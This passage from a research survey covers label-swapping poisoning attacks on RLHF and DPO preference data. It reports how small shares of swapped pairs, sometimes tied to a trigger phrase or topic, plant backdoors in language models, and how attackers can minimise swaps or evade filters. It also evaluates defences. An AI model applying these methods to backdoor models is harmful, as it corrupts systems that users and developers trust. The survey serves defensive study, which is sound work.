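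Wu and colleagues then trained a language model on the poisoned scores. With 1 per cent of the labels swapped, the model chose a randomly selected target answer 93 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent without an attack. With 5 per cent swapped, it did so 99 per cent of the time. They ran this experiment once and tested no smaller share on the language model, so it is unclear whether 0.3 per cent would also have been enough. The same kind of attack was weaker in other settings. In two of three simulated robots, swapping 10 per cent of the labels succeeded only slightly more than half the time.

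### Swaps limited to a topic or phrase

Swapped labels, like flipped ones, are more effective when the altered examples share a pattern. When Rando and Tramèr altered only the most harmful conversations about one harmful topic, the backdoor reached the language model with 3 per cent of the data altered instead of 5. It worked well on that topic but spread little to others.

As in the green-car attack, the attacker does not need to add a mark. *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* describes an attack that swaps preference labels to favour longer answers, but only for questions that begin with one common word. The attacked model gave longer answers than an unattacked one to 70 per cent of test questions that began with this word and to 54 per cent of other questions. Two equally wordy models would each give the longer answer about half the time, so most of the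 effect was confined to questions that began with the chosen word.

Whoever runs the training software could make such swaps automatically. In the attack that *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes, the platform searches a customer's data for comparisons on a chosen topic and swaps the labels on some or all of them. The reward model then misjudges answers on that topic.

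### Swaps under direct preference optimisation

DPO has no second stage to weaken an attack. *SAFER* (2025) cites an earlier study in which poisoning 0.5 per cent of the preference pairs planted a harmful backdoor in a language model trained by DPO. Rando and Tramèr needed ten times that percentage with RLHF, although the two studies differed in more than the training method.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test, *PoisonBench*. They added a phrase to 5 per cent of the prompts, swapped the preferred and rejected answers to those prompts, and trained 22 language models by DPO. They preferred to swap pairs whose answers were similar in overall quality, which makes the false labels less obvious. Each attack targeted one quality of the answers, which a separate reward model scored. When the phrase was present, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points and instruction-following by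 15 to 48, but truthfulness fell by at most 20 and honesty by at most 12. Without the phrase, scores changed by less than 1.5 points on average.

In the swapping experiment by Fu and colleagues, the average drop in score grew with model size in all six model families tested at more than one size. For example, it rose from 16 to 33 points as the Qwen-2.5 models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models may have lost more simply because they started with higher scores. Fu and colleagues conclude that size has mixed effects on vulnerability, but this is true mainly of their other attack, which rewrites answers to mention a brand or politician. None of the language models in these swapping experiments is newer than 2024, so the results don't show how the strongest current models would fare.

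Changing the training formula gave limited protection. A variant of DPO designed for noisy labels reduced the average drop only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. Another variant, IPO, reduced it to 22.7, but the model's helpfulness score moved further from normal when the phrase was absent.

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) changed only labels. They started with an existing attack that swaps 5 per cent of the pairs to make answers longer, then searched for a smaller set of swaps with the same effect. The table shows how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on the original labels. The last column gives the reduced share of pairs swapped in brackets.

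| Data and model | 5% swapped | Fewer swapped |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 40% (4.3%) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 29% | 29% (4.5%) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 25% | 37% (4.6%) |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 27% (3.5%) |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 108% | 87% (3.5%) |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 163% | 127% (4.0%) |

The method can reduce the number of swaps because a linear reward model depends on the labels only through a sum. Each pair contributes the difference between its two answers' features, and a swap reverses the sign of that contribution. HH-RLHF has 160,800 pairs, but each answer has only 3,072 to 5,120 features, so many sets of swaps produce nearly the same sum and the attacker can pick a small one. The method did not reduce the number of swaps on a data set of 3,820 pairs. The theory assumes fixed features, but DPO changed the whole model in these tests,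 which may be why the smaller attacks on HH-RLHF were weaker.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, use the same property to calculate how many swaps an attack on a simplified, log-linear language model requires. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the true labels, measured at the model the attacker wants. Training can settle on that model only if the swaps cancel g. Each swap adds a fixed vector no longer than 2β to the gradient, so the attacker needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) swaps. Finding the smallest set is still NP-hard, but the attacker can add up the effects of swaps without retraining the model, which was impossible in the attacks on support vector machines. In a test with 50 real comparisons, their algorithms recovered all seven swaps of an attack the researchers had constructed. In a full language model, the effect of each swap changes as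 the weights change, so the calculation is no longer exact.

### Does disagreement reveal a swapped pair?

A second reward model can be used to check each label, but it will often disagree with honest labels too. Suppose 5 per cent of 100,000 pairs have swapped labels, chosen at random, and the second model agrees with honest labels 73 per cent of the time, like Rando and Tramèr's unpoisoned one. It would flag 3,650 of the 5,000 swapped pairs and 25,650 honest ones, so only about one flagged pair in eight would be an attack. Removing all the flagged pairs would cut the swapped share from 5 to 1.9 per cent and discard 29 per cent of the data. That might stop an attack that needs 5 per cent of labels swapped, but not one that needs 0.3 per cent. Swapped labels would also be harder to detect if the attacker chose only pairs whose two responses were close in quality.

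The second model must not have learned from the same labels. After training on data with 5 per cent of pairs altered, Rando and Tramèr's reward model preferred the attacker's choice on 72 per cent of marked test pairs, so it would accept most of the false labels. Wu and colleagues tested a related filter, which trains a model on the poisoned data, removes the pairs with the highest loss and trains again. Neither this filter nor two other defences significantly affected their language-model attack. When an attacker swaps most comparisons between similar answers, the false labels are consistent with one another and the model fits them easily.

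Independent reward models look more promising. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways to clean preference data before training an 8-billion-parameter model by DPO. The best method removed a pair if most of six public reward models disagreed with its label. The table shows the average score that another reward model gave the trained model's answers.

| Data set | No cleaning | Vote, then remove | Vote, then swap back | Remove, using models trained on the same data |
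|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.33 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 3.89 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6.48 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 6.53 |

Removing doubtful pairs improved results on all four data sets, while flipping their labels back worsened results on three. However, these data contained ordinary disagreement and mistakes, not a planned attack, and nobody knew which labels were wrong. The scores therefore show that the filter improved training, but not what share of flipped pairs it would find. The scores also came from a reward model, which may favour filters built from reward models.

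*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how each comparison affects a reward model and flags the suspicious ones, which people can then check. Human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabelled, a high enough rate to make manual review practical. However, a wrong label does not show that the person who gave it was dishonest.

A defender can also limit the damage without identifying which labels were swapped. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai remove the pairs whose answers differ most in their features, since swapping these would shift the gradient furthest. In a test on 160,000 comparisons with 30 per cent of the labels swapped, the defence reduced the model's divergence from an unattacked one from 0.155 to 0.018 when the attacker swapped the pairs with the greatest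 potential effect. That attack suits the defence unusually well because it targets the kind of pairs the defence removes. Against swaps chosen to steer the model towards a particular target, adding pair removal to a penalty on large weight changes reduced the divergence by only a further 9 per cent. With fewer swaps, the loss of honest data could outweigh the benefit.

### Federated fine-tuning

No published study appears to have combined swapped preference labels with altered updates in federated learning. The closest is *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), in which clients jointly fine-tune a language model and malicious clients train it to refuse requests on a chosen topic. It compares poisoning the data with changing the update directly, but the poisoned data are examples of refusals, not swapped preference pairs. When 10 per cent of the clients were malicious, the model refused fewer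 than 10 per cent of requests on the topic under either attack, and changing the update worked slightly better.

Scaling should strengthen an update trained on swapped pairs as it does any other update, but detection could work differently. Defences that compare the output weights for a source class and a target class don't work on a reward model, because it has only one output. Early in training, a client that swapped all its labels would still send an update almost opposite to the one its true labels would have produced. If it swapped only the pairs on one topic, the correctly labelled pairs in its data could hide the difference.
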